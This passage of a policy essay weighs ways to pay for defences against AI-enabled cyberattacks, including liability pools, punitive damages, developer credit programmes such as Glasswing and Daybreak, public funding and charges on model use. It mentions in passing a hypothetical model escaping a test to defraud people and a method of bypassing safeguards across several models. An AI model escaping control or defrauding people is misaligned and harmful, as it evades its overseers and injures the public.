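One weakness of the suggested inputs is that compute and revenue measure a firm's size, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. In the fourth column, C could double its spending on safeguards and still owe $8.75 billion. The last column cuts C's score by a fifth for good safety practice and divides the full $25 billion among the firms again. This saves C $1.2 billion, but someone has to judge its safety, and B and D will contest the judgment because they pay for the discount.

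Friedman's main claim is that firms would start watching one another. If A has a 1 percent chance each year of causing this accident, the expected cost to its competitors is $250 million a year. If $100 million of inspections and shared safety tools would halve that chance, the competitors would save $125 million between them. B would save the most, but only about $56 million, so no competitor would pay for the work alone and they would have to agree to split the cost. Friedman expects such agreements, along with joint insurance like the mutuals that many large American law firms have formed.

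The competitors would need some power over A as well as a reason to use it. They can offer A better safety tools, but they can't make A use them or delay a release. A's own incentives barely change, because it stands to lose the same $15 billion with or without the scheme. A mutual would have more influence because it could refuse to insure A, which would be very expensive for A if insurance were compulsory.

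Friedman would normally wait until A had run out of money before charging anyone else, so that A could not take risks at its competitors' expense. But letting A collapse could be unwise if it were close to an important safety discovery, or if a less responsible company might buy what was left. Friedman therefore also considers having the others start paying once the damage reaches a fixed amount, or treating their payments as loans that A must repay.

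### Liability without a pool

Other reformers want stronger liability but would not make competitors guarantee one another. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would let courts award larger punitive damages after a near miss, an accident that could easily have become a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the loss that could have been expected beforehand, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which Weil co-wrote. If an AI-assisted attack did $200 million of damage to a water system, and a court found that the attack had a 1 in 100 chance of doing $100 billion, the court could add $1 billion to the award.

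This has an advantage over a pool, because the worst catastrophes might leave no solvent company to sue, and a near miss lets a court charge for the risk while the developer can still pay. But the court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen, and experts for each side would presumably disagree by several orders of magnitude. Punitive damages also make liability harder to insure, so other scholars would limit or abolish them in this area. Weil would allow insurance, but have it start only after a company has exhausted its own assets.

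The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill on strict liability, relies on developers' own money. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The last test has no minimum cost, so a successful attack on one city's water supply might qualify. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. A developer that released an open-weight model would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving that model or its descendants. The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products, so their developers would face the same kind of claims as manufacturers.

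The catastrophe bill has no cap, no insurance requirement and no pool. Its joint liability covers only developers that contributed to the model that caused the harm. If A built its model alone, the victims in the example would collect $15 billion and go uncompensated for the other $25 billion. If A had adapted B's model, the victims could also sue B for the full amount, and B could then try to recover A's share. B would not have to pay for a disaster it had done nothing to cause, which many people will find fairer than Friedman's scheme. But the victims' chances of full compensation would depend on who else had worked on the model.

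### Paying for defence before an accident

A pool pays only people who have suffered damage, so a hospital that replaces its software in time to stop an attack cannot claim anything, and neither can curl's maintainers. No American operator has ever paid a retrospective premium for a competitor's accident, so a defence programme that depended on those payments would have received no money since 1957.

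Some of the money could still help before losses occur. An insurer can require safeguards before it sells a policy, which should reduce attacks, but the developer would be spending the money on itself. A mutual could pay for safety research, which Trout and colleagues regard as one of its main attractions. They also suggest that a government that agreed to cover losses above the pool could charge developers for that cover and use the income to manage disruption caused by AI. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes basing such a charge on risk and spending the income on safety research. Only the government's charge could readily pay for a hospital's defences, and using it that way would make it, in effect, a levy.

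In theory, a pool might also fund hospitals' defences out of self-interest. Suppose its members would owe $5 billion if attackers used one of their models to shut down a region's hospitals, and the chance of that is 1 percent a year. Spending $20 million on the hospitals' networks would be worthwhile if it halved the chance, since it would save the pool an expected $25 million. But the pool has this incentive only for attacks that would make a member liable. If attackers were more likely to use a foreign open-weight model, the same spending would protect the hospitals just as well but save the pool almost nothing.

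### Proving that a member is responsible

All these schemes depend on a court finding that a particular developer caused the damage. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't make companies bear their costs unless they are also legally liable. Friedman accepts that shared liability has the same limitation, because a firm's competitors have little to fear if courts rarely hold that firm responsible in the first place.

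Liability for nuclear accidents is unusually easy to assign, because radiation comes from a plant with a known owner, and after a severe release the owner must give up most of its legal defences. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network may have used three models, or a stolen one, and has no reason to admit which. Legislators might also bar claims against developers over such attacks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers that obtain an approved safety certificate from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Under that rule, a pool of certified developers would probably not pay for most criminal attacks.

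A fund could pay victims who cannot win in court. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes guarantee schemes, at least partly funded by the AI industry, for harm that nobody could have foreseen or that would be too costly to litigate. Victims would get help sooner, but a scheme that pays without identifying who was responsible gives firms less reason to be careful, unless their contributions depend on how they behave.

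Ramakrishnan (2026) goes further in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that liability is inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects makes matters worse. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate and reduce the risks beforehand. Trout and Friedman do not offer their schemes as complete substitutes for regulation, so the disagreement is mainly about how much liability can achieve.

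### A small club of competitors

Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine cooperation on safety under antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to coordinate in ways that harm customers, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption would be hard to draft. If four developers agree to hold back a dangerous model for six months, they are taking a safety measure but also restricting supply, so an exemption for such measures would also allow a good deal of supply restriction. Inspections raise a similar difficulty, because a firm checking a rival's safeguards would learn about the rival's unreleased products. An independent insurer could inspect every firm and keep its findings confidential, which is a good reason to prefer Trout's arrangement to direct monitoring by competitors.

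The small number of firms is a problem for any AI pool. Ninety-five reactors can raise $15 billion at $158 million each, while five AI developers would have to contribute $3 billion each. The largest companies could afford that, but they could also cover a loss of that size on their own. In practice they would be guaranteeing smaller competitors, and might well demand strict entry conditions that keep new firms out.

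AI losses are also more likely to occur together. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect could affect thousands of customers at once. A new method of bypassing safeguards might work on several companies' models in the same week, making the firms that are supposed to help pay for A's accident liable for accidents of their own. Even if only A were at fault, investors might lose confidence in the whole industry just as the payments came due, and B might then struggle to raise its $11.25 billion. Nuclear operators spread their payments over years for similar reasons, but a hospital that has lost its systems needs the money immediately.

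Some disasters would be too large for any pool to cover. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If four developers could each pay $100 billion, they would cover 2.5 percent of that cost.

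## The case for voluntary programmes run by developers

Developers can start helping defenders within weeks, whereas a levy or a liability pool needs a law, an agency to run it and probably several years in court. Only developers can give defenders access to a model before it reaches the public, including any attackers. Supporters of voluntary programmes argue that speed and early access matter most when capabilities change every few months. They add that a developer can redirect its help as soon as the threat changes, while a law has to specify in advance how the money may be spent.

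Supporters' best example is Project Glasswing. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*). Six weeks later, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla, which also tested the model, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, progress report, May 2026).

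Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months. Defenders with early access could use that time to make repairs. Vermont's slow progress with its climate law suggests that no levy could have been introduced that quickly.

This is an argument for early access, not against a levy, because a government could tax developers and still leave them free to share unreleased models. To show that a levy would do harm, supporters of voluntary programmes would need evidence that developers share less when they have to pay.

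### The sums and the terms

Anthropic promised Glasswing $4 million in cash and up to $100 million in credits for free use of its models. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, which help maintainers with security, received $2.5 million of the cash, and the Apache Software Foundation received the other $1.5 million (Zemlin, 2026, *Introducing Project Glasswing*).

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. In August the company launched the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source projects, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October it added free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers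 to the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted defenders access to its cybersecurity models. On September 3, 2026, the company committed $1 billion to an extension that gives priority to water systems, electric grids, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). OpenAI wants them to use the full amount within six months. Later in September, it also opened Daybreak to Ukraine, according to Stan's *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (2026).

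OpenAI says the $1 billion covers subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. One partnership is a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which American states and localities share warnings about attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* more bluntly describes the money as credit for OpenAI's own products.

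The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, makes grants instead. In mid-2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for resilience, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. The programme covers defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for organisations with few resources, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In March the foundation had promised $1 billion in grants over the following year for a wider set of causes, including health research and jobs (Fortune, 2026). Its largest pledge is $25 billion "in the years ahead", which it will split between resilience and work on curing diseases. Zaremba does not say how much each will get, and $130 million is about 0.5 percent of that pledge.

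Earlier programmes were far smaller. Google and Microsoft started Alpha-Omega with $5 million in 2022. In June 2023 OpenAI opened a $1 million grant programme for defensive cybersecurity, some of it in credits. That October the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, partly from philanthropists. The fund supports outside research on testing models, so it does little directly for a hospital. The same four companies and others also joined Akrites, a joint effort to fix flaws in critical open-source software, according to Akrites' announcement, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*.

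| Programme | Promised | Form | Paid or used | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cybersecurity grants, 2023 | $1 million | Cash and credits | Some grants made | OpenAI |
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | Over $10 million | Cash | Some grants made | The fund's administrators, with expert advisers |
| Glasswing donations | $4 million | Cash | All paid by August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Glasswing credits | Up to $100 million | Credits | No total in Anthropic's updates of May, June and August | Anthropic |
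| Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Credits | A few pilot grants planned as of August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Credits, training and support | OpenAI's target is full use by March 2027 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Foundation resilience grants | Over $130 million | Cash | Not yet final in mid-2026 | The foundation |

Of the $139 million that Anthropic promised through Glasswing and the Defender Advantage Fund, less than 3 percent was cash.

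### What a dollar of credit costs

Companies value the credits they donate at list price, which can be well above what it costs them to run the model. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview for Glasswing participants at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose the model reads 20 million tokens and writes 4 million to scan a large program. The scan uses $1,000 of credits. If the computing costs Anthropic $400, the donation costs it only that much, because it has already paid to train the model.

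Some recipients will never use all their credits, and others will become paying customers. Suppose a developer promises $1 billion in credits, recipients use 70 percent of them, and each dollar of use costs the developer 40 cents to supply. If recipients then continue a tenth of that usage at full price for three years, the developer earns $70 million a year, or $42 million after computing costs. These percentages are illustrative, and none comes from OpenAI.

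| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Credits promised, at list price | 1,000 |
| Credits used | 700 |
| Cost of supplying them | 280 |
| Later profit from recipients who become customers | 126 |
| Net cost to the developer | 154 |

On these assumptions, the developer gives up about 15 cents for each dollar of the headline figure. The true cost could be much higher. If the developer's data centres are full, every free scan displaces a paying customer and costs nearly the list price. The developer also has to pay staff to provide training and on-site help.

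A discount can cost a developer even less than a credit. A week after announcing its $1 billion commitment, OpenAI offered every verified government body half-price access to Daybreak Blue, its service for common defensive work. If the service costs OpenAI 40 cents to provide per dollar of list price, the company would still make 10 cents per dollar of list price after the discount. If it counted such discounts towards its commitment, it could meet part of it at a profit.

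Credits can also be worth less than their face value to the recipient. A water utility that would have paid $20,000 for scans gains roughly $20,000 from a $100,000 credit, and it cannot use the rest to hire an engineer. But the public could not buy Mythos Preview in April 2026, so early access may have been worth far more to Glasswing's partners than the credits were. It also isn't necessarily bad if a utility later becomes a customer, since it may keep paying because the tool works. Still, $1 billion in credits is a much smaller contribution than $1 billion from a levy, which hospitals could spend on staff or on any supplier's products.

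### How many flaws Glasswing has fixed

Outsiders can measure only the open-source part of Glasswing. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products quietly, and that those repairs do not appear in Anthropic's public register. Anthropic keeps a running count for open-source software. The May figures below for reports and patches come from a copy of its dashboard text in Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

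| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, maintainers had patched more than six times as many flaws as they had by May. But the number of reported flaws without a patch also grew, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Many of those reports were recent, and Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details.

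The security firm VulnCheck judged the results much more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's register. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September, but only 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 flaws had gone to maintainers but were not marked "fixed". By this count, about 4 percent of the flaws sent to maintainers had been fixed.

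Cornelißen explains why VulnCheck put the share of reported flaws that had been fixed at 4 percent and Anthropic put it at 12 percent. Anthropic counted all 629 reported flaws that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only the 217 of these that the register lists as fixed. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review with an advertisement for its own products. But even by Anthropic's count, seven out of eight reported flaws had no patch.

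VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. It treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be true, but a programme that got flaws fixed before attackers could use them would produce the same low number.

The quality of the reports is hard to judge as well. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94 percent as real flaws. Anthropic's percentage includes flaws that were already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, and it covers less than half of the findings. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the same outside check. At curl, Stenberg had assessed 25 of 34 such reports by early November. He rejected 19 because they were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low severity.

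When Anthropic launched its October programmes, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

### Why credits can't replace staff

Other projects have backlogs like curl's, because someone who knows the code still has to handle each report. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch each serious flaw that Mythos Preview found, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. OpenSSL, which supplies encryption for much of the internet, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to around 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that people using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Even some banks told the security company Chainguard that they had access to frontier models but could not fix everything the models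 found.

Anthropic has the same shortage. By October it had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws and reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It responded by offering projects the reports without human review, which is faster for Anthropic but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the guide to the service, recommends it for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. The service is therefore poorly suited to the overworked volunteers who most need help.

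Companies with their own security staff patch many more flaws. In three weeks, business customers used another Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100, compared with the 97 that open-source maintainers had patched by about the same date. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, without having to go through volunteers. So credits are most useful to organisations that already have engineers, most of which could have paid for the tools themselves.

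If an engineer costs $150,000 a year and finishes one patch every two weeks, dealing with the 4,458 reported flaws that had no patch in November would take about 171 engineers for a year and cost around $26 million. That is less than the face value of the Defender Advantage Fund, but credits can't be used to pay salaries. This rough estimate may be too high, because some of the two weeks is probably waiting time and some reports are false alarms, or too low, because new engineers would need months to learn the code and earn the maintainers' trust.

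Models can do some of the fixing. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, was sceptical at first but later told Zemlin that some AI-written patches were "pretty good". Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies, had turned more than 20,000 findings into over 2,000 patches across 500 open-source projects by June, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Athena also removes duplicate reports and groups the rest before maintainers see them. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat fixed more than 400 flaws in widely used Java libraries (Gonzales, *IBM and Red Hat Fix 400+ Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

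Cornelißen, who runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws, checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 reported flaws. The sample is too small to prove much, but it is some evidence that careful checking matters more than producing many more findings.

Developers have started to adjust their programmes. The Defender Advantage Fund prioritises patching, and OpenAI's pilot combines access with training and hands-on help. OpenAI says water utilities that received emergency support after attacks used it to write and verify patches without interrupting the water supply. Credits can pay for much of that work if the utility has someone to supervise it.

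### What a voluntary promise leaves open

Critics object that a developer can withdraw its help whenever it likes. A utility that comes to rely on Daybreak may have to start paying, or do without, once the subsidy runs out. Supporters can answer that laws are not permanent either, since Congress let the Superfund taxes lapse. Anthropic has also expanded its programme several times since April. A binding contract, such as a five-year agreement between a developer and a state's water utilities, would be a stronger answer because the utilities could enforce it.

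Developers also choose which costs to help with. Their large credit programmes are for cybersecurity, which their models do well and their customers already buy. A health agency preparing for an outbreak gets nothing from these programmes, although the OpenAI Foundation's grants may help. Companies sensibly give what they are best at giving, and governments could fund the rest, but taxpayers would then pay for whatever developers did not want to fund. This freedom to choose causes further problems when developers fund research into their own models.

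Nobody has a right to this help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying does not guarantee eligibility, funding or access. Anthropic considers open-source projects case by case and usually turns away new ones. It declined to name the 150 organisations it admitted in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily tell who missed out. It may have a good reason, because a list could help attackers choose targets. A public fund would also have to reject applicants, but a legislature can require it to publish its criteria and hear appeals, which a developer's programme has no obligation to do.

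The hardest objection to answer is that other developers can contribute nothing. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic support Akrites, but its founding companies do not include Meta or any Chinese developer. A company that stays out saves money and still benefits if better defences limit attacks and public anger at the industry. Supporters can point out that generous companies gain customers and perhaps political goodwill, and that a national levy would also be hard to collect from foreign developers of open-weight models. But it would apply to domestic competitors, so a developer that already gives a lot might be better off with a levy.

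## The case for making others pay

Some opponents of a charge on developers would fund defence from general taxation, and others would charge the companies that wrote or run insecure software. Many also object that AI models both protect and endanger people, so a charge based only on the harm would be too high.

### Defence as a job for taxpayers

Everyone benefits from armies and disease control, whether or not they pay for them, so governments fund both from general taxation. If a region's hospitals can keep working through a cyberattack, everyone who lives there is safer, including people who don't use AI. A general tax spreads the cost widely, and nobody has to establish whose model an attacker used. Ministers can also move the money from protecting software to controlling disease outbreaks when the threat changes.

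The British government took roughly this view in October 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government's first responsibility was to protect the public and that it could not rely solely on developers to manage the risks. The statement extended a programme that uses frontier models to secure government software, but proposed no charge on the companies that make the models. Narayan did tell developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

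In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the task to the creation of the factory inspectorate in 1833. Earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and the first inspectorate had only four inspectors. The comparison is a good argument for public spending on expertise. But the inspectors' job was to make mill owners obey the law, presumably at the owners' expense, so it is a weaker argument for making taxpayers cover the costs an industry creates.

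The money followed on October 24, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set aside £130 million for AI cyber defence. A National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve the country's defences, will get £60 million of this, and a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy will get £70 million. Another £120 million will go to AISI. A new laboratory for detecting biological threats will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, so even the British plan depends partly on what developers choose to give.

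These are small sums for a government. According to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), Britain expects to pay an average of £14 billion a year more in debt interest than it forecast in the spring. The full £130 million is less than 1 percent of that increase. The Budget also scraps a planned tax on gas bills so that the government, rather than gas customers, will pay for hydrogen projects.

However, the same Budget doubles a surcharge on bank profits for 15 months to help households with energy bills, even though the bills rose because of a war in the Middle East, which the banks did not cause. The government has a strong reason to organise defence because it is a public good, but that doesn't settle which tax should pay for it. Britain could fund the same programmes with money from developers.

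Supporters of a levy reply that public budgets move too slowly. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced the National Cyber Shield months before it received this money, when the government was still "laying the groundwork" (Computer Weekly, *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*). The Treasury's announcement came after a week in which software flaws forced government websites across Europe offline, and it gave no date for using the new tools (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). Ball, who opposes making developers liable for their customers' misuse, describes a similar problem in the United States, where the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips lacks money and works with outdated computers, even though it often has support from both parties.

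This is a fair criticism of annual budgets, but a levy would also take time to pass. A legislature that wanted to give defenders dependable funding could promise it several years ahead, whether the money came from the budget or a levy.

### Who can fix the flaw most cheaply

The argument for charging software vendors and system owners starts from the limits of what public money can do. In the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), Jarvis told companies that no government could make their security decisions for them. The argument also draws on two well-known ideas in the economics of law.

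In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that it takes two parties to produce a harm. If sparks from a train burn a farmer's crops, the railway could run fewer trains, but the farmer could also plant further from the track. We can't tell which change is cheaper just from knowing that the sparks came from the train. Coase argued that if the two could bargain at no cost, they would arrive at the cheapest solution whichever of them the law made pay for it.

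Suppose a program has a flaw that its vendor could fix for $10,000. If the vendor does nothing, 5,000 customers must each spend $200, or $1 million in all, to work around it. If the vendor is liable for those costs, it will fix the flaw. If it isn't, the customers could offer it $20,000, or $4 each, and it would still fix the flaw. Society saves $990,000 either way.

In reality, 5,000 strangers will not organise a $4 collection. *Pollution Externalities*, a Cato Institute article, similarly explains that people who suffer from a factory's smoke do not pay it to stop because negotiating costs too much when there are many victims. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, therefore argued that the law should place the cost on the least-cost avoider, the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply. The developer's $5 million in the table is an assumed loss of sales.

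| Who acts | Cost | What happens to the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor fixes the program | $10,000 | It is gone |
| 5,000 customers work around it | $1 million | It remains |
| An AI developer delays a model that could find it | $5 million | It remains until another model or person finds it |

If a government charged the AI developer $1 million and gave the money to the vendor's customers, the customers would be no worse off, but the vendor would still have no reason to spend $10,000. This is the best argument against making developers pay for other companies' bad software.

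European law already partly follows this reasoning. According to Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), the Cyber Resilience Act requires producers to ship products without known exploitable flaws and to fix new ones without delay, and a separate directive makes operators of essential services manage their own vulnerabilities. Michael Price of VulnCheck said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* that users bear more of the burden in the United States. He would like more regulation there but warns that it could slow innovation.

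Ball adds that the law rarely holds the provider of a basic technology responsible for what customers do with it. A power company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Ball would accept holding a developer liable if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, but fears that victims of misuse would sue whoever had the most money. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had harmed someone with Manus, Anthropic would have been by far the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm.

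That argument is about lawsuits and is weaker against a levy, which does not require a court to blame anyone. Ball also acknowledges that governments regulate many of these basic industries heavily instead of relying on liability.

The least-cost rule also works poorly for free software. Stenberg and a few volunteers can fix curl most cheaply, but they would probably stop maintaining it if the law made them pay for every flaw. A sensible version of the rule would charge the companies that put curl in their products, since they could easily pay someone to do the work.

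### Whether victims should get the money

Economists have another reason to be cautious about compensating victims. In their 1975 book on environmental policy, William Baumol and Wallace Oates distinguished externalities like dumped rubbish, which can't land on two fields at once, from those like smoke, which one person can breathe without leaving any less for others. For harms like smoke, they concluded that the efficient policy is to tax the polluter without compensating the victims, because people who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves.

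Attacks on software are more like smoke, since breaking into one hospital doesn't make the next one safer. In *Depletable Externalities and Pigouvian Taxation*, Freeman disputed the distinction between depletable and undepletable externalities and argued that what matters is whether victims can control their exposure at no cost. Hospitals can't, so on either view efficiency doesn't require compensating them.

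Suppose a hospital could spend $50,000 on new software and so avoid an expected loss of $200,000.

| What the hospital receives | Net cost if it replaces the software | Net cost if it does not | Does it replace the software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Full compensation for any loss | $50,000 | $0 | No |
| A fixed $40,000 grant, whatever it does | $10,000 | $160,000 | Yes |

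Baumol and Oates wanted the polluter to pay, although people sometimes use this result to argue against charging polluters. Their objection applies to compensation that rises with the victim's losses, which a liability pool provides. It does not apply to a fixed grant for better defences, although a hospital that expects a grant next year may put off buying software this year. The case for compensation after an attack has to rest on fairness to patients and staff, who usually had no say in what software the hospital bought.

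### Who sets the deadline

Vendors and system owners can reply that they did not choose the timing. Many of these flaws had gone unnoticed for years, and a vendor might have removed them cheaply during ordinary upgrades. Now it has to find engineers in a hurry, and its customers have less time to patch. Kevin Jones, head of security at Bayer, said at a conference covered by *Infosecurity Europe* that companies used to allow seven to ten days to test and install a patch for a flaw not known to be under attack. Vendors had told him that attackers now needed only six hours and 40 minutes after a patch came out to start exploiting the flaw it fixed.

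If a repair that would have cost $10,000 in a normal year costs $25,000 in an emergency, it seems reasonable to hold the vendor responsible for the first $10,000 and the developer for at least some of the other $15,000. The developer may also be the least-cost avoider of the rush, because a single delay gives every vendor more time. If the delayed model in the earlier example could find 1,000 such flaws, the $5 million delay would cost $5,000 per flaw, which is less than the extra $15,000 for each emergency repair. The delay is worth much less if a rival is about to release a similar model, so the effect of diffusion on responsibility matters a great deal.

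### Counting the benefits

Defenders use frontier models too. In two British pilot programmes, officials used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code, according to Narayan's statement to Parliament.

Benefits like these would change the worked example at the start, in which the developer made $100 million while outsiders spent $150 million on extra security. Suppose no safeguards are available, but the model gives outsiders $90 million of benefits that they don't pay for, such as safer free software. The release is then worth $40 million to society, but a charge for the full $150 million would stop it. A charge of $60 million, the harm minus the unpaid benefits, would leave the developer a profit of $40 million.

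Supporters of a charge answer that developers already earn revenue from the benefits but don't pay for the harm. This is true of anything the developer sells. If a bank pays a developer to scan its software, the developer has already been rewarded, and a discount on the charge would reward it again. But when a model makes curl safer, the owners of devices that contain curl pay the developer nothing, so a fair charge would give credit for benefits like that. Faivre and Cen suggest that governments unsure of the harm can set the tax deliberately low, which would still raise some money with less risk of stopping useful work.

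They warn that a tax could drive activity abroad and lead companies to cut research. Ball thinks even a few months' delay could matter in competition with China. A charge on closed models could also send customers to open-weight ones, whose developers can't monitor use. Charging for use within a country, wherever the developer is based, would reduce the incentive to move, but it would be hard to apply to models that people download and run themselves.

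### When customers pay the charge

The company that sends the money to the government is often not the one that ends up poorer. Incidence is the term for who bears a charge after prices and wages have adjusted. In a competitive market, with a small charge on each unit sold, the approximate rule is

buyers' share = supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)

The supply response is the percentage by which sellers offer more when the price rises by 1 percent, and the demand response is the percentage by which customers buy less. Suppose, for illustration, that a charge on model use raises $1 billion, and that hospitals, security firms and other defenders make a fifth of all purchases. A market with only a few large sellers may not follow the rule closely.

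| Situation | Supply response | Demand response | Buyers pay, $ million | Defenders' part, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers have few alternatives | 3 | 1 | 750 | 150 |
| Customers can easily switch to open-weight models | 1 | 3 | 250 | 50 |
| Data centres are full and supply is fixed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, defenders would pay $150 million towards their own protection. They would still gain overall if they received the full $1 billion, but the grants might go to hospitals while security firms paid the higher prices. Governments would also pay more, because they buy access to models for their own defences. Other defenders would pay indirectly. According to Saini, in *AI Openness*, some security companies pool the flaws that frontier models find and supply the fixes to paying subscribers before publishing them. These companies could add the charge to their subscriptions.

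Two common objections to a charge are that developers will pass it on to customers and that it will drive customers to open-weight models. The table also shows that these objections partly cancel out. Developers can't pass on much of the charge if customers can easily switch. If they can pass on most of it, customers probably have few good alternatives, so few will leave.

Faivre and Cen point out that a corrective tax often works by raising prices, which discourages the harmful activity. But a higher price for a hospital's security scan discourages something useful, while criminals who use downloaded models pay no charge. A legislature could exempt defensive use if it had a way to tell defenders from attackers, who may ask a model to search for the same flaws. A government could rely on checks like those OpenAI already uses to vet defenders for its Daybreak programme, but developers would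 then be deciding which of their own sales were exempt.

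## Who caused the cost once a capability has spread

A developer asked to pay for defence can reply that a rival would have released a similar model within months, so society would have had to spend the money anyway. This is often true. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with Google close behind. It is easy to list so few developers but hard to show what difference any one of them made, which weakens Frazier's hope that their small number would make the bill easier to divide.

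### One example for every rule

Suppose a leading developer releases a model that can break into hospital and water networks. A competitor releases an equally capable model eight months later, and a third publishes an open-weight version after twelve months. Attackers need a year from the first release to use the capability on a large scale, so defences must be ready by then.

Defenders have seen the capability coming and start work in month 0 no matter who releases it. Their programme costs $6 billion if they have two years to build it and $9 billion if they have only one, because the shorter schedule means paying overtime and competing for scarce engineers. Each extra month between one year and two saves $250 million.

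| Earliest release | Time to build defences | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, month 0 | 12 months | 9 |
| Follower, month 8, if the leader did not exist | 20 months | 7 |
| Open-weight developer, month 12, if neither of the others existed | 24 months | 6 |

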